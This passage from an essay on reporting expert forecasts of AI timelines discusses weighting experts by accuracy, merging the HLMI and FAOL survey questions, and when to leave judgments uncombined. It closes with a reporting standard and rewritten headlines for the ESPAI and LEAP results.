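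An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, except that anyone whose accuracy score is below a cutoff gets zero weight. Rosa's ranges may be narrower than Quinn's, but not by enough to make up for an accuracy score thousands of times lower.

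Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions has good evidence behind it in the fields where people have used it, including engineering, volcanology and public health. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies. For each study, they calculated the weights from most of the test questions and checked the combined forecast on the rest. Weighting by accuracy did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies.

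That test used questions much like the ones that set the weights. No such questions exist for transformative AI, which has never happened and will happen at most once. An organiser would have to set the weights using short-term forecasts about benchmarks or revenue, and hope that people who are good at those are also good at dating an event decades away. The AI Digest results give little reason to think so, since accuracy on benchmarks hardly differed between people with early and late timelines.

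Shared causes are also a problem for Cooke's test, which treats each question as a separate trial. If ten AI questions all depend on whether one training method works, an expert who was wrong about that method looks badly calibrated on all ten and loses all weight for a single mistake. The weights could also reverse from one year to the next. Someone who thought in early 2025 that FrontierMath scores would stay near 40% for two years would have looked very accurate in December 2025 and badly wrong by September 2026.

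The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) could hardly use the method, because its short questionnaire has no test questions of this kind. LEAP is better suited to it, because the same people regularly give ranges on many subjects. Within a few years, its organisers could check whether panellists who were accurate on one subject were also accurate on the others. If they weren't, there would be little reason to give them extra weight on the date of artificial general intelligence.

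## How to report a divided survey

Most people learn about a survey like the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) from a sentence someone else wrote about it. That sentence usually has room for only one number, so the writer has to choose which to report.

### Which numbers people repeat

Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 ESPAI paper. Eleven gave none of its numbers, one gave dates for two narrower tasks, and one gave only the risk of extinction. Of the other seven, six gave only the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and one gave the forecasts for both HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL).

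Seven articles is a tiny sample, and Google's ranking isn't a random draw. Even if it were, the true share of such articles that give only HLMI could be anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. It is harder to attribute to chance that the six authors who gave one forecast all chose the same one. If each had tossed a coin, the probability of that would have been 1 in 32.

Three of the six articles are about catastrophic or existential risk from AI, and an early date makes that subject more pressing. A simpler explanation for citing 2047 is that the HLMI forecast comes first in the paper's abstract, two sentences before the FAOL forecast, so an author looking for one date would stop there.

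Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* covered the first results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in late 2025. It reported that experts gave the rapid scenario "only a 23% chance of actually happening", and that most of them disagreed that AI would reach superintelligence by 2030. The 23% was an average of predicted vote shares, which the Forecasting Research Institute had already misreported as a probability. Gizmodo itself added the claim about most experts and superintelligence. An average of 23% can't show what most experts think, and the part of the survey's scenario that Gizmodo quoted didn't mention superintelligence. The article also counts superforecasters among the experts, although LEAP recruited them as a separate group.

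Corrections don't reach every copy of a claim. The institute fixed the wording of *Introducing LEAP*, but an automatically generated summary in the comments still states that experts give very rapid progress a 23% chance.

### The dispute over a single headline

Adamczewski thinks a single number will spread whatever the organisers do, so they should choose it themselves. Publishing the HLMI and FAOL results separately may encourage some readers to think about the difference, but he thinks it more often lets readers pick the year that fits what they already believed. He therefore pools the answers to both questions. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

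The survey's history partly supports him. In the first round, Grace and colleagues listed three "framings" for obtaining HLMI predictions: a direct question about HLMI, the occupations question, and a question about recent progress. If HLMI and FAOL are two imperfect measurements of the same opinion, averaging them is ordinary practice.

The main objection to the merged forecast is that it combines answers to two different questions. Each respondent gave dates for all tasks or for all occupations, and some may have thought of these as different events. After testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suspected that people might think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. If so, the merged date mixes forecasts about software with forecasts about robots.

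Merging also hides the 69-year gap caused by wording, which is among the most important things a reader could learn from the survey. That gap still widens the range that Adamczewski reports as disagreement. Suppose everyone asked about tasks gave a 60% chance by 2048, and everyone asked about occupations gave 1%. The middle half of the merged answers would run from 1% to 60%, exactly his published range, even though everyone who answered the same question agreed. Real respondents disagreed a great deal within each question, so wording can explain only part of the range, but a reader can't tell how much from the merged figure.

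The equal weights are also a choice. Counting every answer once would give HLMI about 69% of the weight and, if the curves are averaged, raise the merged forecast for 2037 from about 20% to about 24%.

Adamczewski replies that ESPAI already merges answers to differently worded questions. The 2047 date combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, even though the two groups' forecasts were 17 years apart. Grace and colleagues weight the groups equally because they don't know which wording is more accurate. Anyone who objects to merging on principle would have to separate these groups too, and would have four forecasts instead of a single headline date.

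This is a good answer to a blanket objection to averaging, but the two cases differ. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions share a definition, and a consistent person's answers to both would lie on the same curve, so averaging them reduces the error in measuring one forecast. The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in their definitions, their instructions and the questions that come before them, so averaging them may blend forecasts of two events.

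Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging HLMI and FAOL is an improvement, but very confident in showing the range of responses. A writer with a few words to spare can instead give both dates in one clause: "2047 or 2116, depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations". This shows that wording matters, and it is harder to quote only one of the dates than if they were in separate sentences. If there is room for only one result, the merged forecast is probably better than the HLMI date alone because it reflects both questions.

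### Adamczewski's recommended summary

His suggested text explains that experts were forecasting when it would become feasible to automate every task or occupation. It says the median expert gave a 20% chance of this by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and that the middle half of experts gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048.

The word "feasible" makes clear that the forecast isn't about adoption, and the two dates show how uncertain it is. Readers would get neither point from the 50% year, 2073, alone. The forecast gives a 60% chance that automation becomes feasible in the 55 years between 2048 and 2103, a 20% chance that it does so before 2048, and a 20% chance that it does so after 2103 or never.

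The range from 1% to 60% shows how far apart the experts are. Without it, readers would probably take 20% as the shared opinion of the field.

Adamczewski admits that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103. Both years come from fitted curves. He suggests that writers could round them to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything of value, and rounding would also make the dates look less precise.

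Where space is tight, he offers a version in which automation is "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 but "probably will (80%)" be feasible by 2103. The percentages in brackets are worth keeping because people interpret such words differently. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a 2014 talk, Morgan described an exercise in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote down the probabilities they thought words like "likely" stood for. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied between advisers by a factor of about ten thousand, and some advisers' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely".

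In his shortest version, he leaves out the percentages and writes that experts think full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. A reader could easily take "most likely" to mean nearly certain, but it stands for a 60% probability.

Only the shortest version specifies that the respondents were AI experts, and all three omit the survey's date and the assumption about science on the HLMI page. He was writing roughly a year after the survey, when its date mattered less than it does now.

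### When to leave forecasts uncombined

Some critics in the neighbouring field of expert elicitation object to publishing a combined forecast at all. Researchers in that field interview a small number of specialists at length about an uncertain quantity, such as how much the climate would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, warned climate researchers that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. For example, if 60% of AI researchers think that current methods will lead to HLMI, it doesn't follow that this outcome is 60% likely.

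Morgan generally prefers to show the range of experts' judgments without combining them, mainly because experts may be using very different models of how the world works. In that case, the combined curve may not represent anyone's judgment. For example, if one expert thinks that AI will soon automate its own research and another thinks that current methods are a dead end, neither view implies a date halfway between their forecasts.

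He is firmest about forecasts that will go into a non-linear model, meaning one whose output doesn't change in simple proportion to its inputs. Multiplying two uncertain inputs is enough to cause trouble. Suppose an analyst estimates AI's effect on total output by multiplying the share of work that AI can do by the gain in productivity on that work. Two invented experts, Sam and Tess, supply the inputs:

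| | Share of work AI can do | Productivity gain on that work | Effect on total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Tess | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Average of the inputs | 30% | 60% | 18% |

Sam and Tess agree that output will rise by 10%, but averaging their inputs gives 18%. Drawing each input at random from their two values wouldn't help, because a quarter of the draws would pair Tess's 50% with Sam's 100% and give a rise of 50%, which both of them would reject. The analyst should run the model once with Sam's numbers and once with Tess's, and compare the results.

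A report can also show how each group's forecast would affect a decision. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests that differing judgments may reveal schools of thought among experts, and that it may be best to test the effect of each judgment separately. If those who expect transformative AI in the 2030s and those who expect it in the 2070s would both fund the same safety research, a government can fund it without settling who is right. If the first group would prepare for an emergency and the second would train more researchers, a plan based on a median of 2050 could be wrong under either forecast.

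There is also a good case for combining respondents' forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1999), writing about risk analysis, note that analysts consult several experts to get as much information as possible, especially when hard data are scarce. A combined distribution summarises that information. Someone who has to set one budget needs an overall probability. If the organisers don't supply it, readers who know less about the data will weight the forecasts themselves, perhaps by relying on the expert they remember as most convincing.

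Morgan's advice also comes from a different kind of study. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes scientific and engineering elicitation as work with about ten carefully selected experts, and contrasts this with projects that collect probabilities of newsworthy events from large pools of forecasters. A chart can show ten curves clearly, but not 1,714. The ten are also chosen to cover the main schools of thought, and Morgan says that, unlike in polling, the aim is usually not a representative sample. ESPAI's organisers wanted to describe a whole field, so for them the share of people who hold a view is itself a finding.

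The individual answers also differ in quality. Morgan gives the example of interviewing a colleague about how long it takes to drive to the airport. The colleague first says it takes 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Nobody questions ESPAI respondents this way. Some of the spread in a 15-minute survey must come from hasty answers, and combining many answers reduces that kind of error.

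It seems reasonable to combine ESPAI's HLMI forecasts and show the range around the result, since the answers are widely spread but don't form two clear camps. Morgan's advice fits the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 better. These cluster near 0% and near 100%, so a histogram would be more informative than any combined probability. Grouping respondents by their theories of AI progress would be better still. ESPAI's date questions don't record those theories, but LEAP collects written reasons that could be used to group its respondents this way.

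### A short reporting standard

Each of the problems above has a fairly cheap remedy. A report of a forecast should state:

- The exact question, because the label isn't enough. Müller and Bostrom used "HLMI" for machines that can do most human professions, and ESPAI uses it for machines that can do every task.
- Any condition. Müller and Bostrom's form, like ESPAI's HLMI page, told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Dropping the assumption turns a forecast for a smooth future into a forecast for every future.
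- Who answered that particular question, how many of them there were, and when.
- The method, at least to the extent of saying whether the figure is a middle answer or comes from an averaged curve.
- Two points on the curve. The FAOL results show why, since the 50% date in 2023 was earlier than in 2016 but the 10% date was later. A writer with only one of those dates would get half of the change wrong.
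- The range across people, with a note of what share of the answers it covers.
- Any subgroups that the organisers chose before seeing the answers, with the size of each group and the spread within it.

The survey date is the easiest item to get wrong, because papers circulate for years. Müller and Bostrom's paper appeared on a preprint site in August 2025, about twelve years after they finished collecting answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) already treated those answers as out of date, because advances in deep learning might have led experts to expect HLMI sooner.

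Forecasts can now go out of date within weeks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on one quarter's problems. The problems change, so later scores could be lower. Even so, a headline giving the 2030 forecast without the survey date would have been badly misleading on the day it appeared.

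### Two headlines rewritten

The abstract of the 2023 ESPAI paper reports a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. It is better than most sentences that cite it, because it also gives a 10% chance by 2027 and states the assumption that science continues undisrupted. But it omits that the machines must also be cheaper than people, and that the question was about feasibility. It gives the number of people surveyed as 2,778, although 1,714 answered this question, and it leaves out how much they disagreed about the date.

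A headline that fits the standard might be:

> In 2023, AI researchers saw a 20% chance that machines could do every job task by 2031, and an 80% chance by 2110

The first paragraph below it would supply the rest:

> In October 2023, 1,714 researchers who had published at leading AI venues forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their average forecast reached a 20% chance in 2031 and an 80% chance in 2110. Among those asked about 2043, the middle 70% gave chances from 4% to 75%. Another 774 researchers forecast when machines could do every occupation. Their average forecast did not reach 20% until 2051 and was still below 50% in 2100.

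The 80% date depends heavily on fitted curves, since the last year on the fixed-years form was 2063, so a cautious editor could change "in 2110" to "after 2100". The paragraph doesn't mention subgroups, but it could reasonably add that people who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates, because that difference has appeared in every round.

For LEAP, *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts consider it "more likely than not (60%)" that AI will give substantial help with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The 60% is the median. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, so they predicted the opposite. The sample was also smaller than the full panel of 339, because 277 experts took part in that wave, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). A better headline would be:

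> Experts split in 2025 over whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040

And the paragraph below it:

> In August and September 2025, 277 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. The four groups, of 57 to 97 people each, gave broadly similar forecasts.

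The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 heading about artificial general intelligence (AGI), with its "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", is harder to correct. A writer can add the missing condition, that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and say that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. But the announcement doesn't show how much the experts' forecasts for the year varied. The institute would have to publish the range covering the middle half of the experts' 50% years.
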